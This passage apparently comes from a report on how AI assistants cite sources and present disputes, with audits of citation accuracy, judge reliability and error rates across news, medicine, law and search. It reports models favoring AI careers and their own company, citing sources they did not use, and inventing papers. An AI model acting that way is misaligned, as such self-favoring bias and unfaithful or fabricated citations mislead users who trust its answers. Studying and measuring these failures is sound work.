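- The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for closely matched jobs outside AI. The adjusted difference was 7.5 percentage points.
- Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent. In the matched records, AI jobs actually paid 2.7 percent more.
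- The models overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programs by about 28 percent relative to similar computing programs.

All eleven models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the degree estimates. But high salary estimates for AI are compatible with high estimates of its danger, and the experiments didn't cover risk. In Kauk's study, the models' median extinction estimate was twice as high as the researchers', although the models' mean was lower, so favoring AI careers does not seem to come with a simple tendency to play down the danger.

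Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers consider using AI systems from more than one company. This could expose a preference specific to one company's models, such as Claude's tendency to favor Anthropic, but not a preference shared by every company's models. The close agreement in Kauk's study suggests that models may share many preferences on AI risk. To detect a shared bias, users would have to compare the models' answers with other sources, such as the survey data or the researchers' own writing.

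## Checking whether citations support the text and name the right people

Anyone can compare a sentence with the source the assistant cites for it, whether the sentence comes from a retrieved passage or from the model's memory. Researchers were making this comparison systematically by 2022. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang studied how far people could verify the answers of generative search engines, and Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark in which models cite passages sentence by sentence. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the method to audit commercial assistants.

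### Two tables and three measures

The auditors split an answer into statements, usually single sentences, and fill in two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first table records which sources each statement cites, and software can read these from the answer. The second records which sources support each statement, whether or not the answer cites them there, and a person or a model judge has to decide every cell.

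Suppose an assistant answers a question about the invented dispute over training on human ratings. It lists three sources. Lindqvist's 2021 essay argues that the method will fail. A paper by another researcher, call him Okafor, summarizes her argument and replies to it. A news article describes Okafor's experiment. With the two tables laid over each other, the result is:

| Statement in the answer | Lindqvist's essay | Okafor's paper | News article |
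|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lindqvist argues that raters cannot judge work they do not understand. | cited, supports | supports | |
| 2. Okafor replies that other AI systems can help them check it. | | supports | cited |
| 3. In his experiment, raters with AI help found more of the errors planted in short programs. | | cited, supports | supports |
| 4. Most AI companies now use his method. | | cited | |

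The answer makes four citations. There are five pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites the source in two of them. This gives three measures:

- Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement: 2 out of 4, or 50 percent.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting pairs that the answer cites: 2 out of 5, or 40 percent.
- The rate of unsupported statements is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports: 1 out of 4, or 25 percent. Greetings and other filler don't count as relevant.

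Statements 2 and 4 both lower citation accuracy, but statement 4 is worse because none of the sources support it. The news article cited for statement 2 doesn't support it, though Okafor's paper does.

Thoroughness needs the most care because poor citations can raise it. An assistant that cited all three sources after every statement would score 100 percent on thoroughness, but its accuracy would fall to 5 out of 12, or 42 percent. Citing Okafor's paper for statement 1 would also raise thoroughness, to 60 percent, although the paper rebuts the view in that statement and is therefore a poor source for it.

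### What DeepTRACE found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine had contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The audit counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. The five deep research modes scored as follows:

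| Deep research mode | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |

Evidently, neither searching in many steps nor a cautious tone guaranteed balance. Copilot had the most one-sided answers, but the model judge rated none of them "strongly confident".

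Many of the debate questions were leading (for example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"), which probably raised the one-sided rates. When the researchers asked GPT-5 why we should ban bottled water, it mostly gave reasons for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, mostly reasons against. Someone who asks for one side's reasons has arguably received what they asked for, but they may mistake it for the whole debate.

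The standard for balance was also very lenient, which would have lowered the rates. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements, and a single opposing statement was enough for a report to count as balanced. Because the errors push in both directions, we can't tell from the figures how often these systems would give a one-sided answer to a neutral question such as "Will present training methods work on more capable systems?" The audit sorted statements only into for, against and neutral, so it could not have detected when an answer left out a third position.

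A different problem is that the figures for unsupported statements are hard to reconcile with those for citation accuracy. An average Perplexity report contained about 6 citations and about 30 statements, about 7 of which counted as relevant. If 58 percent of the citations were accurate, three or four citations in each report pointed to a source that supported the sentence. But if 97.5 percent of the relevant statements were unsupported, only about one report in six contained a supported relevant statement. Multiplying averages gives only an estimate, and some accurate citations may belong to sentences that the judge considered irrelevant, although the judge's instructions described cited sentences as almost always relevant. Copilot's figures conflict in the same way.

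GPT-5's 12.5 percent, at the other end of the range, also looks odd. Its thoroughness, share of relevant statements and share of necessary sources are all exactly 87.5 percent, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The audit is good evidence that unsupported statements were common in 2025, but weaker evidence of their rate in any one product.

### Audits from 2026

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. The share of citations that passed the fact check was lower, ranging from 38.9 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8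 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results are a warning that a page on the right subject may not support the sentence that cites it.

Letting the models search more made their citations less accurate. When the researchers limited GPT-5.4 to 2 tool calls (searches and similar actions), 78.6 percent of its citations passed the fact check. That share fell to 45.9 percent with a limit of 10 and to 16.7 percent with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0 percent with a limit of 2 to 57.9 percent with a limit of 150. The average drop for the two models was 42 percentage points.

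Onweller and colleagues suggest that models get overloaded and mix up facts from different sources. But their scoring method may account for part of the drop. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence in the passage, and checked each sentence against one source at a time. For example, the sentence "Lindqvist expects the method to fail, but Okafor expects it to hold up with help" might cite each author. If neither source covers both views, the sentence fails twice, even though the two sources together support all of it. Longer searches probably produce more sentences that combine sources, and such sentences are common in accounts of disputes. An auditor can avoid the problem by splitting these sentences by person or by judging all the cited sources together.

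In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which citations go wrong in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, several agents search, take notes and pass them to a lead agent that assembles the report. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the share supported by their own citations was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

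In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports began with the lead agent. About 31 percent of all the errors were statements that the responsible agent's inputs did not support. In the rest, the content followed from the inputs, but the agent had relied on uncited material or dropped some or all of the citations. AI-Q's search agents made mistakes in 3.8 percent of the excerpts they took from single documents, but in 62.0 percent of the sentences they wrote to summarize all the results of a search. An account of a dispute has to combine documents, so it depends on the step these systems did worst.

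Two simple changes seemed to help AI-Q cite its sources properly. When Hirsch and colleagues gave its lead agent excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes, the share of properly cited sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent on a larger set of questions. Telling the lead agent not to use information without a citation raised it to 69.6 percent. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be considerably smaller or larger than five points.

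### How far to trust the judge

DeepTRACE required about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a statement, far more than the researchers could have people make, so they used a model judge. They compared it with two human annotators on 100 decisions and found a correlation of 0.62. If the judge and the annotators each accepted half of the statements, they would have agreed on about 81 of every 100.

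Errors of this size distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of supported statements and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unsupported ones. If u is the true share of unsupported statements, the measured share will be 0.1 + 0.8u. A true rate of 5 percent will appear as 14 percent, and a true rate of 95 percent will appear as 86 percent. The assistants stay in the right order, but the best ones look worse than they are and the worst ones look better.

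The number of sources also affects the score. A statement counts as unsupported only if the judge rejects every listed source, so a single wrong acceptance hides the fault. If the judge wrongly accepts each source 2 percent of the time, independently, an unsupported statement in an answer with four sources will go undetected with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. With 57 sources, YouChat's average, the probability is 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 68 percent. An assistant could therefore improve its score just by listing more pages. Paywalls can lower the score, because a statement could count as unsupported if its only source failed to load, as about 15 percent of the addresses in DeepTRACE did.

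Other audits report how well their judges agree with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Hirsch and colleagues' method chose the same label as people for 76 percent of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The human annotators reached only 0.71 with each other before a third person settled their disagreements, so some of the method's apparent errors are cases that careful people find hard.

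Agreement is higher when the task is narrower. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judge compared medical claims with short verbatim quotes, and its kappa with two annotators was 0.86 and 0.81. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small OpenAI model reached 0.79 to 0.88 on five classification tasks in an audit of citations. Judges also differ in strictness. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

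Much of this disagreement is over partial support, as when "may fail" in a source becomes "will fail" in the answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) gives such cases their own label, between full support and none. DeepTRACE's judge could also answer "partial", but each cell of the final table is either yes or no, so the results depend on whether partial cases counted as yes or no. On alignment questions, dropping a "may" can turn one position into another, so an audit should report these cases separately.

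### Citing a source without having used it

A source can support a sentence that the model wrote without using that source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and helped cause the model to make it. For example, a model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer looks the same as if the model had relied on the document.

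To detect this, the researchers gave Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations, a set of questions with five retrieved documents for each. They then copied a few words from its answer onto the end of a document it had not cited for those words, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well.

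When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases if the document came from an unrelated question, and in 57 percent if the document was relevant but previously uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the planted words. The planted words made the model switch its citation to a relevant passage it had not previously cited for 9 to 15 percent of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. These rates are probably lower than the earlier 57 percent partly because Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence and had to drop the right one to switch, while Command R+ could add the altered document to its existing citations.

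Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that all these results can be read another way. The prompt told the models to answer from the passages, and the planted words were in the passage, so the models may have been following the instruction clumsily when they cited it.

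van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model with 8 billion parameters as it answered simple factual questions. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the main influences. Larger models may work differently.

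A model that reasons in steps can still fail to use what it finds. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used a model to judge whether small search agents' reasoning properly used the text they had just retrieved. The best agent did so about 71 percent of the time on simple questions and 59 percent on questions that required several facts.

A correct but unfaithful citation is still useful to a reader who only wants to verify one sentence, but it is less useful as a sign that the rest of the answer is right. If an assistant describes Lindqvist's position from memory and then attaches her essay, some sentences may happen to match the essay while others describe something she never wrote. A reader who has already confirmed two citations may not check a third.

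Telling a model who wrote a document can also change what it cites. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave three models sets of documents in which only one document contained the answer, and labeled each document as written by a human or a language model. Adding these labels changed the quality of the models' citations by 3 to 18 percent. All three models cited more accurately when the useful document was labeled as human-written and the others as machine-written than when the labels were reversed.

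The effect persisted when the documents stayed the same. On one set of human-written documents, 57.4 percent of Llama 3's citations were correct with the helpful labels and 45.7 percent with the reversed ones. For GPT-4 the figures were 69.1 and 65.8 percent. Replacing the word "human" with invented personal names gave similar results. Abolghasemi did not compare famous authors with unknown ones, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. It is therefore unclear whether an assistant would cite Geoffrey Hinton for an argument that a lesser-known researcher made first.

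### Views credited to the wrong person

A sentence such as "Okafor thinks the method will fail" is a claim about a person as well as the method. The usual checks work less well for such claims. The examples below are invented except where they name real people.

An assistant may credit a view to someone who states it only to rebut it. Suppose Okafor's paper begins, "Once raters cannot follow the work, training on their ratings will fail. This paper explains why that objection is mistaken." If the retrieved passage ends after the first sentence, the assistant may write, "Okafor warns that training on human ratings will fail once raters cannot follow the work." A judge who sees only that passage will accept the sentence. To catch the error, a judge should read the whole paper and check whether Okafor agrees with the words as well as whether they appear. The medical results suggest that short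 quotes make support easier to judge, but short quotes are also more likely to leave out the author's disagreement.

Models may be prone to this mistake because they tend to cite in agreement. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared citation sentences in scientific papers with sentences that models wrote to fill the same places. The models wrote fewer citations that contrasted with or criticized the cited work. This is also difficult to check automatically. When two model judges labeled the purpose of each citation, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.52 on the human sentences and 0.45 on the models' sentences.

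An assistant may also mistake a critic's paraphrase for the original view. Suppose Okafor writes that "Lindqvist believes no training method can work", when she has said this only about training on human ratings. The assistant repeats his version and cites his paper. Even a careful checker who read only that paper would accept the citation. The shortcut that van Dort and Heuss found could make this error more likely. Lindqvist writes as "I" in her own essay and may never mention her name, whereas Okafor names her repeatedly in his reply, so a question about Lindqvist matches the reply better. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the assistant's claim with something Lindqvist wrote or said herself.

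A real source could lead an assistant into the same error. The subtitle of Wells's article overstates Paul Christiano's quoted remarks, and an assistant that repeated the subtitle and cited the article would score perfectly on citation accuracy.

Finally, an assistant may present someone's abandoned view as their current one. Lindqvist's 2021 essay supports the sentence "Lindqvist argues that training on human ratings will fail," but she retracted the claim in 2025. A checker can't learn this from the essay and has to search for her later work, which may not be among the answer's sources. Changing "argues" to "argued in 2021" would make the sentence true whatever she thinks now, but the reader still wouldn't learn of the retraction.

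Hinton's changing estimates would make a good real-world test. If an assistant now wrote "Hinton puts the risk above 50 percent" and cited his remark from April 2024, an audit that compared the sentence only with its source would pass it, even if he had since given a different estimate.

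## Error rates in news, medicine, law, science and general search

No large audit of assistants' answers about AI alignment seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from other fields, where people have checked thousands of answers but seldom counted the same thing.

### News

One of the largest checks is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that came from audiences. The questions ranged from how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

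Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and covered citations that did not contain the claim, false statements about where information came from, and answers with no source. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 percent of answers, missing context in 14 percent, and confusion of opinion with fact in 6 percent. Including lesser issues, 81 percent of answers were flawed.

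Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls to about 34 percent and the rate for sourcing to about 18 percent. The test may have caused some of Gemini's issues, because every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, a request few ordinary users make. Gemini often attributed its answer to that broadcaster but linked to another source or to none.

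Some of the errors are the kind that would distort an account of a dispute. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician who held that view. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's remark that a minerals deal was "balanced and fair", although the article it cited named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12 percent had significant errors in those quotes.

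These results come from superseded models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistants were already improving. Among answers rated by the BBC alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025, even though the BBC had switched from mostly paid versions to free ones. The EBU does not seem to have published a repeat in 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July. The raters also had an interest in the results, because they worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

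In a newer test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on this 2026 benchmark, its staff hand-annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

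The companies often dispute such tests. After Full Fact ran a separate test using false claims about images and wars, Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel. Google said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when its own staff tried them.

In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer said that a site was partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent.

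NewsGuard chose the twelve sites beforehand, so the audit doesn't measure how often chatbots cite partisan sites when answering ordinary election questions. The ranking is also uncertain, because each chatbot gave 24 answers and ChatGPT led Copilot by only four. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) provides some separate support for NewsGuard's findings. It reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

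Chatbots can still do better than the search results they replace. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false story or accepting a false premise, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The two tests differ, but the comparison is a reminder that people without an assistant also get misled.

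Two further tests show how much failure rates depend on what counts as failure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90 percent failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". In March 2025, the Tow Center at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Fortune (2025) reported that they also made up links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. That failure rate is high, but tracing a passage to its origin is harder than answering a question about the news.

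### Medicine, law and science

The best-known medical test is SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They had seven language models answer 800 medical questions with sources, then used another model to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Doctors checked a sample and mostly agreed with the checking model's verdicts. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times.

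Few medical studies check answers this closely. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care, up to May 2026. Only 41 tested whether answers were faithful to their sources, and 22 checked the evidence in fine detail. Human raters were used in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Seventeen studies went beyond offline tests, for example by trying the system in a clinical workflow. A hospital choosing an assistant would therefore find many accuracy scores but relatively little evidence about citations.

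In law, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three commercial research tools in 2024. Vendors had advertised such products as largely free of invented citations. The researchers wrote 202 queries, including some with false premises, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

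Two of the study's examples are relevant to any field where people change or contest positions. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case it came from. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority.

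These legal tools are now old, and a later comparison was more favorable to AI. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI scored ChatGPT and three specialist legal products on about 200 research questions. The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, compared with 69 percent for a group of lawyers. However, Vals AI didn't test any of the three products in the Stanford study, and its scores combined accuracy with source quality and the usefulness of the answer, so the results can't show whether the earlier hallucination rates have fallen.

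In science, OpenScholar answers research questions using 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2026, found that its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. When GPT-4o answered without retrieval, 78 to 90 percent of the papers it cited did not exist. In blind comparisons, experts preferred answers from a small version of OpenScholar to expert-written answers 51 percent of the time, and answers from a version using GPT-4o 70 percent of the time.

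The comparison with unaided GPT-4o is of little use for judging today's assistants, nearly all of which search before citing. Hirsch and colleagues' audit of newer research agents found worse results than OpenScholar's, although the audit's questions were not limited to science.

### General search

More than 2 billion people see Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 of these answers. A language model split the answers into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each claim with the pages its answer cited.

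The check failed 11.0 percent of claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0 percent of claims, cited pages contradicted 2.7 percent, and they conflicted with each other on 1.4 percent. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon. According to the source, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate may well be lower, because Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather answers also looked much worse than they were, because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

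The error count may also be too low. The software missed about 17 percent of the facts in a sample of answers, so nobody checked those. People reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which were too generous. The model had passed only 40 of the reviewed claims, which is a small sample for finding errors it overlooked.

The cited pages supported 94.8 percent of claims about health and 91.8 percent of claims about science. The credibility of the cited websites was almost unrelated to whether they supported the claims (correlation about 0.045), so Google could cite more reputable pages and still misreport them about as often.

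Oumi, an AI start-up, examined the same product for the *New York Times* but graded whole answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches and found 91 percent of the answers correct with Google's Gemini 3 model. The linked sources were not enough to verify 56 percent of the correct answers, up from 37 percent with Gemini 2. Google says the study has "serious holes".

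One could therefore report that Google's answers are right nine times out of ten, that one claim in nine lacks support, or that more than half of the answers lack full support. These statements are compatible, although they sound like descriptions of different products.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The table gives the unit behind each of the main results.

| Field and source | Systems | Unit counted | What counts as an error | Rate |
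|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, EBU | Four assistants, 2025 | Answer | Any significant issue | 45% |
| News, EBU | Same | Answer | Significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| News, EBU | Same | Answer with a direct quote | Significant error in a quote | 12% |
| News, Forum AI in Bloomberg Government | Four chatbots, 2026 | Answer about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| News, NewsGuard in Novaknown | Seven chatbots, 2026 | Answer to a chosen election prompt | Cites a partisan site | 48.2% |
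| Medicine, SourceCheckup | GPT-4o with web search | Statement | Sources don't support it | About 30% |
| Medicine, SourceCheckup | Same | Answer | Not fully supported | Nearly 50% |
| Law, Magesh and colleagues | Three legal tools, 2024 | Answer | Wrong, or cites a source that doesn't support it | 17% to 33% |
| Science, OpenScholar | GPT-4o without retrieval | Cited paper | Paper does not exist | 78% to 90% |
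| General search, Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, 2026 | Claim | No consistent support in the cited pages | 11.0% |
| General search, Xu and colleagues | Same | Answer | At least one such claim | 58.1% |
| General search, Oumi in The Decoder | AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | Correct answer | Links not enough to verify it | 56% |

Newer models have replaced those behind the EBU, medical, legal and scientific results. Google may also have changed AI Overviews since the spring.

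The error rate per answer is usually much higher than the error rate per sentence, because a long answer has more chances to contain an error. If an assistant's sources support each sentence with probability p, independently of the others, they support all n sentences with probability pⁿ. When p is 95 percent, an answer of 20 sentences has only about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of being fully supported. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require a p of about 99.5 percent. Even at that rate, a report of 142 statements, the average length of GPT-5's reports in the DeepTRACE audit, would be fully supported only about half the time.

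Errors seem to cluster in some answers, while many answers contain none. The AI Overviews contained about 13 claims each, so if 11 percent of claims failed independently, about 22 percent of the answers would be free of errors. In fact 41.9 percent were, though short answers account for part of the difference. SourceCheckup's results for GPT-4o also suggest clustering. If each statement independently had a 70 percent chance of being supported by its sources, even a two-statement answer would have only a 49 percent chance of full support, and the model's answers were generally longer than that. A reader who finds one unsupported claim in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the rest.

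An error rate calculated per citation leaves out uncited sentences. An assistant could cite one easy fact correctly, leave nineteen other sentences uncited and still have perfect citation accuracy.

Researchers sometimes confuse error rates for individual statements with error rates for whole answers. Xu and colleagues write that a 2025 evaluation found 50 to 90 percent of "response statements" lacked full support. They appear to mean SourceCheckup, which reported that range for whole answers. Its figure for GPT-4o's individual statements was about 30 percent, so readers who compare the 11 percent for AI Overviews with 50 to 90 percent will overestimate Google's advantage.

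### How often people misreport their sources

People also cite sources for things the sources don't say. Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies of medical journals, covering about 32,000 quotations. A quotation here means any statement that an article attributes to a reference, whether word for word or paraphrased. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were inaccurate and that 8.0 percent were seriously inaccurate, for instance because the reference contradicted the statement or did not address it.

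The best model that Onweller and colleagues tested as a deep research agent failed their fact check on about 23 percent of its citations. This is somewhat worse than the human error rate of 16.9 percent, but the gap could easily come from differences in the texts and in how strict the judges were. The 11 percent for AI Overviews looks better than the human rate, but Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page on the answer's list supported it, while people checking journals normally look only at the reference given. Xu and colleagues also accepted claims that the sources supported in vaguer terms, and a strict checker of journals might count some of these as minor errors.

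In 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues had the literature agent PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about human genes and compared them with the matching Wikipedia articles. Experts who did not know which text was which judged that the cited source failed to support 13.5 percent of the agent's statements and 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. The researchers built the agent and chose a subject that suits it, since gene articles consist mostly of facts from papers. But the result shows that an assistant can cite more accurately than a widely trusted reference work written by people.

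Human errors also add to an assistant's own. Suppose articles misreport the work they discuss 17 percent of the time, and an assistant misreports the articles 11 percent of the time. If these errors are independent and don't cancel out, the reader gets a faithful account of the original work only about 74 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.89). An assistant can avoid this added risk by describing Lindqvist's position from her essay rather than from Okafor's reply.

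### What carries over to alignment

Alignment questions resemble the EBU's harder questions more than its easier ones. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 40 percent of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator and 38 percent of those about whether climate change is getting better, compared with 9 percent of those about the number of World Cup host countries. The EBU attributes part of the difference to topics that require separating fact from opinion and identifying who holds which view. A question about whether present training methods will keep working would require the same.

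Some of these mistakes would carry over to alignment debates with little change. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed a view about climate change to CBC News, but the closest match the broadcaster's staff could find was interviews with experts. On bird flu, it cited "current expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities", as if the BBC were one of the experts. An assistant could similarly credit LessWrong with a position that one member posted there and many others disputed in the comments.

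Perplexity made a different mistake when it found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made one. An assistant that reasoned the same way when describing a dispute would report that a researcher rejected an argument the researcher had simply not mentioned.

Reposted alignment essays could cause the same problem as the copied articles in the Tow Center test. A citation to a copy may support every sentence and still give the wrong date or omit a correction the author made only to the original. NewsGuard's finding about undisclosed partisanship is also relevant, because many alignment essays come from people who work for AI companies or for groups that campaign about AI. An assistant that names the website but not the author's employer leaves out something a reader would want to know.

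The legal example of the overruled case applies only partly to alignment debates. Lawyers can look up a decision in a citator, a database that records which later courts followed, limited or overruled it. Alignment arguments have no comparable database, so if a researcher withdraws a 2021 claim in a reply to somebody else's post, no record links the withdrawal to the original claim. An assistant is therefore likely to have more trouble with retracted views than legal tools have with overturned cases.

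These error rates do not carry over to alignment debates. News articles usually put their main claims near the top, and Xu and colleagues relied on this when a paywall left them with only a headline and the first paragraphs. A long alignment essay may state a claim in its introduction and qualify it 5,000 words later, so a checker would need to read all of it. However, forum posts and preprints are mostly free to read, so paywalls would block fewer sources than in news or law.

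Xu and colleagues' scoring would also misjudge some good answers. They counted a claim as inconsistent if the cited pages conflicted over it. That rule makes sense for a film's release date, but sources cited on a disputed alignment question should conflict. The rule would rightly penalize "Training on human ratings will fail", but a strict judge might also penalize "Lindqvist expects the method to fail" because Okafor disagrees with her, even though he does not dispute that she said so.

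The kind of text available on alignment makes it hard to guess whether answers about it would do better or worse overall. Xu and colleagues found the highest support in subjects with plenty of authoritative writing, such as health, but alignment has few documents that all its researchers accept. They also left out social platforms, so their results provide little evidence about sources where an important objection may appear only in the comments. Forum authors can edit their posts at any time, as weather sites do with their forecasts, so anyone measuring the error rate for alignment would have to save each source, with its comments, when the assistant writes its answer.

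## How an assistant should present an unsettled question

An assistant that has found every position and cited each one accurately still has to decide how to present them. It could list them neutrally, weight them by how many experts hold each one, explain which points the disagreement depends on, give its own judgment, or decline to judge. Each policy is reasonable, but each can mislead readers in a different way.

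### Five policies

A neutral list requires the least judgment from the assistant. It describes each position in terms its supporters would accept and leaves the comparison to the reader, which seems right when nobody knows how many people hold each view. But readers also draw conclusions from how the positions are divided. In the invented survey of a hundred researchers, 35 percent thought that training on human ratings would hold up with help. If the assistant lists this as one of three positions, a reader who assumes an even split will put its support at 33 percent. If the assistant lists help from other AI systems and help from better-trained raters separately, making four positions, the same reader will put their combined support at 50 percent, even though each sentence in the list is as accurate as before.

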